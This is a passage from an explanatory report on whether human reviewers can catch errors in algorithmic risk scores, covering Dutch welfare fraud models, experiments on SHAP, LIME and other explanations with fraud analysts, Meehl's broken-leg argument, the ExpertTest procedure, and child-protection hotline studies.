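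### Correlated features

The number of features may exaggerate the reviewer's task, because many of them measure nearly the same thing. About 20 of Rotterdam's 315 features concerned language, for example, and people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were also more likely to have a caseworker who doubted they would find a job quickly. The 315 features may amount to only about 30 separate themes, but those would still form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

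Grouping features also works least well for unusual people. Most recipients who speak fluent Dutch have presumably passed the language requirement, so which of the two facts the model uses matters mainly for someone who is fluent but never passed. In Rotterdam's model, the formal requirement had the largest effect of any language feature, and people who had not passed it were almost twice as likely to be flagged for investigation as those who had. A reviewer who thought of "language" as one theme, and had just spoken easily with this person in Dutch, would have no reason to expect that the score was high because of language.

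Some of Rotterdam's features did not mean what a reviewer would assume. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model's input for a caseworker's comment was 1 if the field contained any text and 0 if it was blank. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". Another feature used a number for each person's language, and half the people in the data had a 0. The city's director of income said the city did not know what this meant.

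### Making the model simple

The organisation could use a model that is small enough to follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this would help people notice a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment where the two versions of the model gave different predictions.

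The researchers presented the model to some participants as using two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and to others as using all eight. They showed the calculation to some participants and hid it from others. At New York prices, the two-feature calculation added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

The simple, visible model was the easiest to retrace, and people who saw it guessed its predictions better than any other group. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version.

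The researchers used apartments with odd layouts to test whether people noticed the model's large mistakes. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The participants' own price estimates for this apartment show how far they corrected the model.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the calculation |
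|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one tenth as high | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the people got a warning about odd layouts | People corrected the mistake less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

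Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the layout. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes. But on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, the visible eight-feature model led to the worst estimates.

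The participants were not professionals, and they were estimating prices rather than judging fraud. Anyone could have spotted the mistake by noticing the three bathrooms. A fraud analyst might look harder, but might also face errors that are much harder to see. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a reviewer who can follow the calculation will catch its errors. Someone who works out that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 has confirmed that the prediction follows from the formula, and may feel reassured.

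The visible formula did help the researchers. They could see how much it added for each bathroom, so they knew which layouts would produce bad predictions. But they worked this out without time pressure, before any participant had a case to judge.

Amsterdam tried a small model on real welfare applications. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to find applications that deserved investigation, which had been caseworkers' job. Like Rotterdam's model, it used boosting, but it was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each feature, and sometimes for selected pairs of features, then adds them up. Smart Check had only 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city had considered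 more features but cut the number after a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected. With 15 features, the model could have at most 105 pair terms, and a caseworker with a chart for each feature could probably retrace a score in a few minutes.

Smart Check still failed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a trial on past applications in which the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers removed most of this gap by changing the weights of the training cases, and the city then used the model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.)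 In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a faulty application than the ones caseworkers had started. The city shelved the model in late November 2023.

Rotterdam paused its much larger model in 2021, after a critical external review and internal tests that showed bias. The city had changed the set of features four times without removing the bias. It has since been working on a replacement that it wants to be transparent and easy to explain.

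Rotterdam scored people who were already receiving benefits and Amsterdam scored new applicants, so the comparison is imperfect. But Amsterdam's experience shows that a model can be small and readable and still be unfit for use. An employee was supposed to check every flagged application before the full investigation began, and the city trained its staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. The city found the model's bias by comparing wrong flags across groups of applicants. An employee could not have found it by adding up the 15 contributions to one person's score.

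### Checking without retracing

Reviewers may be able to spot a wrong score without retracing it, just as a shopper billed $900 for a bag of groceries knows that something is wrong without adding up the items. The apartment experiments support this to some extent. One of the odd apartments was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, the people who estimated its price best had no model and looked only at the apartment.

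Reviewers lose little by leaving the retracing to a computer, which can repeat the calculation faster and more reliably. This is a good reason to doubt that the models' complexity makes human review worthless.

The reviewer cannot confirm the model's reasons. Suppose the analyst declines the phone order and writes "new account, expensive item, different address" in the file. Those are the analyst's reasons, but the model may have reached its score of 560 mainly from other features, or the price may have lowered the score. The merchant's analysts sometimes saw a list of influential features next to the score. This list, known as a feature attribution, is an attempt to show the model's reasons.

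The UK regulator's criterion is that reviewers understand the system's logic. For a model with hundreds of features, an organisation can reasonably ask only that they know in general what the model uses and where it tends to fail. The analyst can still check the inputs, judge the order independently or ask whether 560 is plausible without knowing how the trees produced the score.

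## Whether explanations of the score help the reviewer

A feature attribution, such as the list the merchant's analysts sometimes saw, divides the score among the features used to compute it. Researchers have tested whether such lists help fraud analysts make better decisions.

### Dividing up a score

An attribution starts from a baseline, usually the model's average score over many past orders. Each feature has a contribution, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. In SHAP, the most widely used method, the baseline and all the contributions add up exactly to the score.

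Suppose that the merchant's baseline is 300 and that SHAP divides the phone order's score of 560 like this:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Account is two days old | +75 |
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +55 |
| Same device used three other cards this week | +50 |
| Customer ordered at 3 a.m. | +25 |
| Email address contains the customer's name | −20 |
| Order costs $400 | −15 |
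| **Six displayed features together** | **+170** |
| **105 features not displayed** | **+90** |

The analyst sees only the first six rows. Those six features bring the score from 300 to 470, which is below the 500 at which the merchant starts to review orders. If the score had included only those features, the merchant would have approved the phone order automatically. The other 90 points come from 105 features that the analyst cannot see, none of which contributed more than 15 points.

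Real models can spread a score across features at least this widely. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 280 features that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The bank's analysts get an explanation based on ten features. Across 400 customers, the 15 most influential features accounted for only about 46% of all the points added and subtracted. The bank selects the ten largest contributions separately for each customer, so they may cover more than that, but the explanation probably still leaves out a large part of the score.

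### Where the contributions come from

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the score and the baseline. Dividing this difference is difficult because a feature's effect depends on which other features are already known.

The small invented tree with two questions shows how SHAP deals with this. It gave large orders from new accounts a score of 8%, while the average over all 20,000 orders was 2.8%. Someone who first learns that the account is new should raise their estimate from 2.8% to 14%, then lower it to 8% on learning that the order is large. Someone who first learns that the order is large should go from 2.8% to 6.7%, then to 8%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two sequences.

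| | New account | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Account age first | +11.2 | −6.0 |
| Price first | +1.3 | +3.9 |
| SHAP (average) | +6.3 | −1.1 |

With more features, SHAP averages over every possible sequence. The contribution of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. *d* is the total number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of sequences in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. 111 features form about 2.6 × 10³³ sets in total, but a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the exact answer quickly.

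TreeInterpreter, another method that the merchant's analysts tried, uses only one sequence, the one in which the tree tests the features. If the small tree tests the account first, TreeInterpreter assigns the price a contribution of −6.0. If the tree tests the price first, the contribution is +3.9. Both trees give every order the same score, but the analyst would see the high price in green with one tree and in red with the other.

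LIME explains a score using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes thousands of altered copies of the order, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The contributions come from this formula, so they may not add up to the model's score, and a new random set of copies can change them. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, found large discrepancies between LIME's formula and the model on a card fraud dataset with many non-numerical features.

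The contribution SHAP assigns to each feature depends on the comparison group. If the small tree's baseline is the average score of past frauds rather than of all orders, the explanation starts at about 10%. The new account then adds about 4 points and the price subtracts about 6, so the price moves to the top of the list. Psychoula and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and found no obvious comparison group for fraud.

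An analyst may see quite different reasons for the same score, depending on the explanation method. Jesus and colleagues report that, at the merchant, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three of their six displayed features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of these appeared in nine out of ten of its explanations.

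### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Jesus and colleagues tested all three methods on the merchant's analysts. The analysts reviewed 200 transactions with only the data, 200 with the data and the score, and 300 with the score and an explanation from each method. All the transactions came from the review band, but the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent.

With the data only, the analysts were right in 62% of cases. With the score, they were right in 51%, about as often as a coin toss. With explanations as well, they were right in between 57% (TreeInterpreter) and 60% (SHAP). These figures are only weak evidence that the score made the analysts less accurate and that explanations recovered most of the loss. The fall from 62% to 51% was significant only by the study's lenient standard, which accepts a one in ten risk of a false finding, and the results with explanations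 did not differ significantly from those of either other set-up.

Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 transactions in each set-up and let the analysts escalate. They also added two placebos. One listed features picked at random from the model, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

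Their main measure was money. From the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts, they estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value and declining a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. At these costs, an analyst should decline an order if the probability of fraud is above about 21%.

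| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
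| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce losses. They caught about the same share of frauds as before and declined fewer honest customers, a mistake that costs less than missing a fraud. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case came from fewer escalations, because the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. Without this addition, the average time per case fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

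None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and placebo explanations, which listed random features, led to about the same accuracy and losses as the real ones. If the real explanations helped by showing how the model worked, they should have done better than the placebos.

The real explanations did raise the analysts' confidence. With the score alone, they said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases. This rose to 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Losses were also highest with LIME, though the difference was not significant.

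The analysts could tell that the placebos were poor. They rated the information on the screen much lower with placebos than with real explanations, and even lower than with the data alone, although the placebo screens included all the same data. Yet they did not escalate more cases or make clearly worse decisions. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another described reading them carefully and double-checking them. Double-checking may explain part of the lost time.

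### Why the experiments disagree

The analysts approved most transactions in both experiments. This lowers accuracy a lot when half the transactions are fraudulent and very little when 15% are. Someone who approved everything in the later experiment would have been right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any of its set-ups.

If fraudulent and legitimate orders are equally large on average, a reviewer who approved every order would lose the merchant about 13% of the possible revenue, compared with 9% to 12% for the analysts. The analysts were therefore useful, even though their accuracy suggests otherwise.

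The fraud rate also affects the comparison between set-ups. Suppose the analysts in the earlier experiment had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate orders, but with 15% fraud instead of 50%. They would have been right in about 77% of cases with the data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy would then have been higher with explanations than with the data alone, so this part of the original ranking depended on the artificial fraud rate.

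The fraud rate cannot explain why the score would still have come last. Chance may be part of the reason, since the analysts saw only 200 transactions in that set-up. They may also have expected the usual fraud rate and trusted the score too much when it was not high. By the later experiment they had more practice and could escalate cases they would previously have had to guess. In both experiments everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the effects of practice and fatigue are hard to separate from those of the score and the explanations.

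Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned transactions to the set-ups at random, so their study can show how its three participants decide. The three were all of the partner organisation's fraud analysts, which makes the result directly useful there. It is weak evidence about analysts elsewhere, or about beginners, who might learn more from a list of influential features.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on catching fraud. Only about 75 of the 500 transactions in each set-up were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of these with the score and 38% with SHAP, or about 37 frauds against 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment found no benefit from explanations, but a small benefit or some harm remains possible. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts got no feedback on their decisions, so they had little opportunity to learn which explanations to trust.

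### Tests with other reviewers

Before either merchant experiment, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alarms in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They showed 102 undergraduates ten people whom a model with five features had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each case first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

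A second experiment, on school grades, had 57 participants and 13 features, and also found no significant improvement. SHAP did change what people noticed. For one student, 2 of 20 participants mentioned the number of absences without SHAP, and 11 of 29 mentioned it with SHAP. These participants had no professional experience with the task, and an explanation can save little work when there are only five or thirteen features. The result is therefore weaker evidence about fraud review than the merchant's.

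*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the merchant's analysts with machine learning models, each trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500. The simulated analysts that received explanations did no better than one that received only the data and the score. This suggests that the real analysts did not miss a strong signal in the explanations. The simulated analysts could also have missed a weak signal, because they had so few transactions to learn from.

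More recent research has not reversed these findings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP with giving no explanation, across 3,735 case reviews. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and one of the five datasets consisted of real card payments. None of the versions made people more accurate, but three made them substantially more confident. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software and was also behind both merchant experiments, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. The main weakness is that they pooled all the datasets and participants, so there is no separate result for professionals judging fraud.

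At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP's contributions into short texts. Analysts had found SHAP charts slow to interpret, and said the texts took less effort and drew their attention to red flags they did not usually monitor. The share of alerts that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, while the monthly number of alerts grew from 211 to 302.

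OCBC introduced a new model at the same time as the explanations and had no comparison group without them, so this result doesn't show whether they helped. The analysts who read the explanations also decided which alerts counted as confirmed, so an explanation that persuaded them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule would raise the success rate. When the bank chose its language model, it scored explanations for 20 alerts, all confirmed mules. The chosen model averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Common errors across the three models it considered included exaggerating how much a feature contributed, occasionally by a factor of ten. Nobody tested explanations for innocent customers. Since the instructions asked for red flags, those explanations might well still read like a case against the customer.

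### The case for explanations

Many supporters of explanations did not intend them mainly for reviewers with a minute per case. A developer who sees that a meaningless account number strongly affects many scores can remove it from the model. Psychoula and colleagues also suggest using attributions to notice when a model's behaviour changes, for example because customers' spending habits have changed. The merchant experiments are not evidence against these uses, because developers can spend hours comparing many explanations.

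Months after a decision, auditors may need a record of what influenced the score. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* recommends SHAP for this, and counterfactuals for disputed payments and analyst review. A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to another result, such as "the bank would have approved this payment from a device it knew". The paper bases these recommendations on its own ratings of the methods and includes no test with analysts.

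Customers can use the reasons given for a decision to check it, since they often know whether a stated fact about them is true. But a reason that satisfies a customer may not help them recognise a mistake. *Credit where credit is due* (FCA, 2025), an online experiment by the UK's financial regulator, tested whether different kinds of explanation help consumers judge if a credit decision is wrong.

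The other defence is that reviewers need better explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. Explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts, but hardly helped them decide whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations added little to what people already knew. The merchant's analysts already looked at addresses, devices and account history, so an explanation that listed the same things might also have told them little.

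*ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of computer security alerts, is more encouraging. An assistant guided people to the features most relevant to an alert, and their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%. On false positives it rose from 0% to 53.8%, the kind of improvement a fraud reviewer needs. But the study was small, and a version of the assistant that interacted with people in several rounds did not improve overall accuracy. These results are a good reason to try similar guidance in fraud review, but not enough evidence to expect the same gain.

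The merchant's analysts wanted to check each stated reason easily against the rest of the data, see how accurate similar explanations had been, and have everything important in one window. These changes would help them use evidence, whereas a more exact calculation of the contributions would leave them with the same six lines to interpret.

### Explaining a score and showing that it is wrong

An attribution, like retracing the calculation, doesn't show whether the inputs are true or the model is sound. In the phone example, 300 + 170 + 90 equals 560 regardless.

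Suppose the customer's account is ten years old, but the database wrongly lists its age as two days. The explanation correctly shows that an account age of two days added 75 points. An analyst who can see orders from 2018 on the same screen may notice the contradiction because the explanation pointed to the account age. This is probably the best use of an attribution in a single case, but it works only if the false input is among the six displayed features.

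Now suppose the account really is two days old, but the model gives too much weight to new accounts and a sound model would have added only 20 points. The analyst sees the same line, "account is two days old, +75". Nothing on the screen shows that the contribution is 55 points too high. New accounts are a familiar warning sign, so the line may even make the score more convincing.

Some of the students in the experiments by Weerts and colleagues treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the model's stated probability when the explanation seemed odd. This approach catches wrong scores with strange explanations but misses those with ordinary ones. It may also lead a reviewer to reject a correct score because its explanation is unfamiliar.

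Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the true answer, and that explanations did not offset the drop. The study can't show whether this happened because people followed the bad scores or because the cases the model scored badly were also hard for people. The merchant experiments have a similar limitation, because they recorded whether analysts judged each transaction correctly, not whether the analysts noticed that a score was wrong.

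Analysts in other fields seem to look for evidence beyond the AI's explanation. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that analysts who decide whether the same person committed several crimes often checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods, even though they could see which features it had used. A fraud analyst could similarly call the customer with the two-day-old account, and might learn that they opened it to buy a phone as a gift.

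## Errors a reviewer can catch in a single case

An analyst who phones the customer can tell an honest gift buyer from a thief whose order has the same feature values, even if the model predicts fraud much better than the analyst overall.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who reviewed the early comparisons of experts and formulas in 1954, also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so it still gives 90%. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore that prediction, even if they aren't good at predicting cinema visits.

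Facts about fraud are rarely so decisive, but they can still outweigh a score. Suppose the phone order's score again converts to a 60% chance of fraud. The analyst asks the card's bank to contact the cardholder, who confirms the order. Suppose the bank would get a confirmation for 80% of honest orders and 2% of fraudulent ones, since some thieves are good at impersonating cardholders. Out of 100 orders with this score, about 32 of the 40 honest ones and one of the 60 fraudulent ones would be confirmed, so the chance of fraud after a confirmation is below 4%.

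A new fact justifies changing the model's estimate only if the model has not already used it. An analyst who raises the 60% estimate because the account is only two days old counts the account's age twice, since the model already includes it. To recognise outside information, a reviewer needs to know roughly which features the model uses, but not how it combines them.

In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a formula make too many. Most reasons for an exception are much weaker than a broken leg, and a reviewer who acts on all of them may well overturn more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

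### Less accurate but still useful

A reviewer can add something to a score even if the reviewer's own decisions are worse than the model's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple model. The outcome *Y* depends on recorded features *X*, on unrecorded information *U* that a person can see, and on chance (ε₁):

*Y* = *X* + *U* + ε₁.

An algorithm has only *X*, so its best prediction is *X* itself. An expert sees both *X* and *U* but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative:

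expert's prediction = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + ε₂.

Here ε₂ is the expert's inconsistency. Depending on how much each quantity varies, the algorithm can be far more accurate than this expert, even though the expert's prediction contains information about *U* that the algorithm lacks. Another expert might ignore *U* and predict sign(*X*) + ε₂, which adds nothing. Both experts could be less accurate than the algorithm, so comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's doesn't show which of them is worth listening to.

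The same thing can happen in fraud review. Suppose an analyst looks at each of 200 orders that have identical features and therefore the same score, and 60 of them are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst would decline | 36 | 44 | 45% |
| Analyst would approve | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| All orders | 60 | 140 | 30% |

The analyst is right about 132 of the 200 orders, or 66%, while approving all of them would be right 70% of the time. But the orders the analyst distrusts are more than twice as likely to be fraudulent as the others, and the score cannot separate the two groups.

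At the large merchant's estimated costs, declining an order makes sense if the chance of fraud is above about 21%. Based on the score alone, the merchant should decline all 200 orders, which would cost it 112 times the value of an average order. Following the analyst's decisions would cost about 107 times that value, if fraudulent and legitimate orders are equally large. The analyst would therefore save the merchant money, though perhaps not enough to justify the time spent on 200 reviews.

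### Testing for outside information

Nobody has a record of *U*, so researchers cannot check directly whether a person uses it. Alur and colleagues developed a procedure called ExpertTest, which gets around this by comparing cases that look the same in the data:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the person made about the other one.
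3. Count the mistakes in the resulting set of judgements.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and note how often the swapped judgements contain fewer mistakes than the real ones.

If the person used only the recorded features, then chance decided which case in a pair got which judgement, and swapping the two judgements should remove mistakes about as often as it adds them. If the swapped judgements almost never do better than the real ones, the person probably knew something about the cases that the features leave out. The share of rounds in which the swapped judgements do better is roughly the probability of doing this well by luck.

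Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to hospitalise 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for such patients, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and sex. The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to return to hospital within 30 days.

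| Who goes to hospital | Patients hospitalised | Correct decisions | Serious cases hospitalised | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by the doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right more often than the doctors were and would have missed almost no additional serious cases. A hospital that looked only at these figures might conclude that its doctors added nothing.

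ExpertTest gave a different result. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' two decisions within a pair can change the number of mistakes only if they hospitalised just one of the patients and just one turned out to be a serious case, which was true of 44 pairs. The doctors had hospitalised the right patient in 42 of these and the wrong one in two, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

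The doctors therefore knew something that the nine facts did not contain. It might have been whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score ignores, but the test can't identify the information. A larger model with data on medication might capture some of it. The result also doesn't mean that the doctors' knowledge affected many decisions, since 956 of the 1,000 pairs gave no evidence either way.

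Bias is also possible, because hospital patients are more likely to get the urgent treatment that makes a case count as serious. Alur and colleagues consider this a limited problem, because a different specialist usually decides on that treatment.

Identical pairs were easy to find with only nine inputs, but they are much harder to find with a fraud model. Suppose each of the merchant's 111 features were a yes/no fact, as likely to be true as false and unrelated to the others. Two orders would then differ in about 55 features on average, and an order's closest match among the roughly 34,000 in the review band would typically differ in about 34. Real features overlap, which makes closer matches possible, but many also have far more than two values, which makes close matches less likely.

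Swapping judgements between such different orders would spoil the test, because even an analyst who only read the recorded features would do better than the swapped judgements and would wrongly seem to have outside information.

One solution is to use the score itself as *X* and pair orders that have the same score. If the merchant's scores are whole numbers, the review band from 500 to 617 contains an average of about 290 orders per score, so there are plenty of pairs. The test then shows whether analysts can distinguish between orders that the model scores as equally risky. An analyst could pass without outside information by making better use of a feature that the model handles badly, but a merchant that wants to know whether its analysts add anything to the score may not care how they do it.

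### Wrong inputs at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare look at how people handle wrong scores in real work. Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will end up in care outside the home or that someone will report the family again. The score draws on government records with hundreds of data elements about the children and adults involved.

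Until February 2019, the software sometimes read counts and yes/no facts in these records as zero, so it could score a parent with three earlier reports as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the correct inputs would have given.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, covers 10,946 reports that workers could choose whether to investigate. The score on the screen was too low in 53% of these and too high in 24%, though usually not by much.

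The workers did not simply follow these scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. In this range, more than half of the investigations of families with underestimated scores led to child-welfare services, compared with 15% of investigations of the other families.

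A high enough score made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it wrongly showed as mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results. The workers could open the original records, which were still correct, and they knew what the caller had said. Many had made such decisions before the county introduced the score, so they knew how to read the records without it.

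A reviewer's experience may matter less than their access to information. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) studied 76 workers at the same hotline and found no evidence that those who had worked there before the score was introduced compensated better for the fault than newer or temporary staff. It also reports that handling a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the written report, while the merchant's analysts have about a minute per case.

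But the study does not show that workers recognised wrong scores. The fault replaced real entries with zeros, so it probably affected families with long records more than others. A worker who saw years of earlier reports in such a record might have investigated regardless of the score. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the errors were not random and that families with underestimated scores may have been at higher risk. They conclude that workers used other information, but this does not show that workers noticed a mismatch between that information and the score.

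The 57% figure is weaker still, because it concerns cases that the screen wrongly showed as mandatory, and the later paper counts only 41 of them. Workers investigated these more often than similar cases without the label, and the investigations led to services less often. This may reflect automation bias, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Cheng and Chouldechova write that the workers did not know about the fault, even though they could see the correct records throughout. Their screens showed a score but none of the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault. It might also have led workers to trust a false zero and not open the record.

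### Good reasons and excuses

A reviewer who has outside information may not use it well. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment for about 12 minutes each. For a random subset of the reports, the teams also had a score from a model with 460 predictors. They were supposed to look at the score only after forming an initial view.

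The caseworkers questioned the score only when it disagreed with them, and then they usually explained why they thought it was wrong and kept their decision. One said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

Some of the explanations were good. The model used past records and nothing from the current report, so its score could not reflect an injury a child had just suffered. In four cases, the teams decided against an investigation because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another, they thought the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent, but the child was staying with a step-parent.

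Other explanations were guesses. Caseworkers suspected that the model gave too much weight to alcohol, but they did not know how it weighed anything. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had affected the score, though the model had no data on criminal records. A caseworker who discounts the score on that assumption corrects an error that does not exist. Because the model lacked this information, the caseworker could have considered it alongside the score.

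The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts.

The study does not report what happened to the children, so it can't show how often the caseworkers were right to dismiss a score. The caseworkers had also only recently started using the tool and knew that researchers were recording them. But the pattern is still a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch errors, because a team that looks for faults only in scores it disagrees with will miss every wrong score that matches its first impression. And with 460 predictors, the team can nearly always think of one that might explain an unwelcome score.

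The caseworkers' judgement is not reliable enough to justify ignoring the score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reports that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had an earlier report about them that nobody investigated. The score in that experiment used only past records that caseworkers could already open, so a score might help them notice what they had overlooked even if it adds no new facts.

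A score did influence decisions in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,752 children's cases, in which supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The difference from Colorado may be because the supervisors had the score while they were still forming an opinion, whereas the Colorado teams had already reached one. This is only a guess, because the counties also differed in other ways.

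### Reviewers who cannot find out more

Little outside information reached reviewers when the Dutch tax authorities checked applications for childcare benefits. In 2013 the authorities began using a model to score applications by the risk that they were inaccurate, and civil servants examined those with high scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servants could not see what information a person's score was based on. Amnesty campaigns against such systems, but its account of the model draws on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority and on government and parliamentary documents.

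The hotline workers in Allegheny County did not get explanations either, so missing explanations cannot be the whole problem. But those workers had the caller's account and the family's records. In the Netherlands, the authorities stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected it, and civil servants then asked the parents for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer, so they could not tell which document to send, even when a single one would have cleared up the matter.

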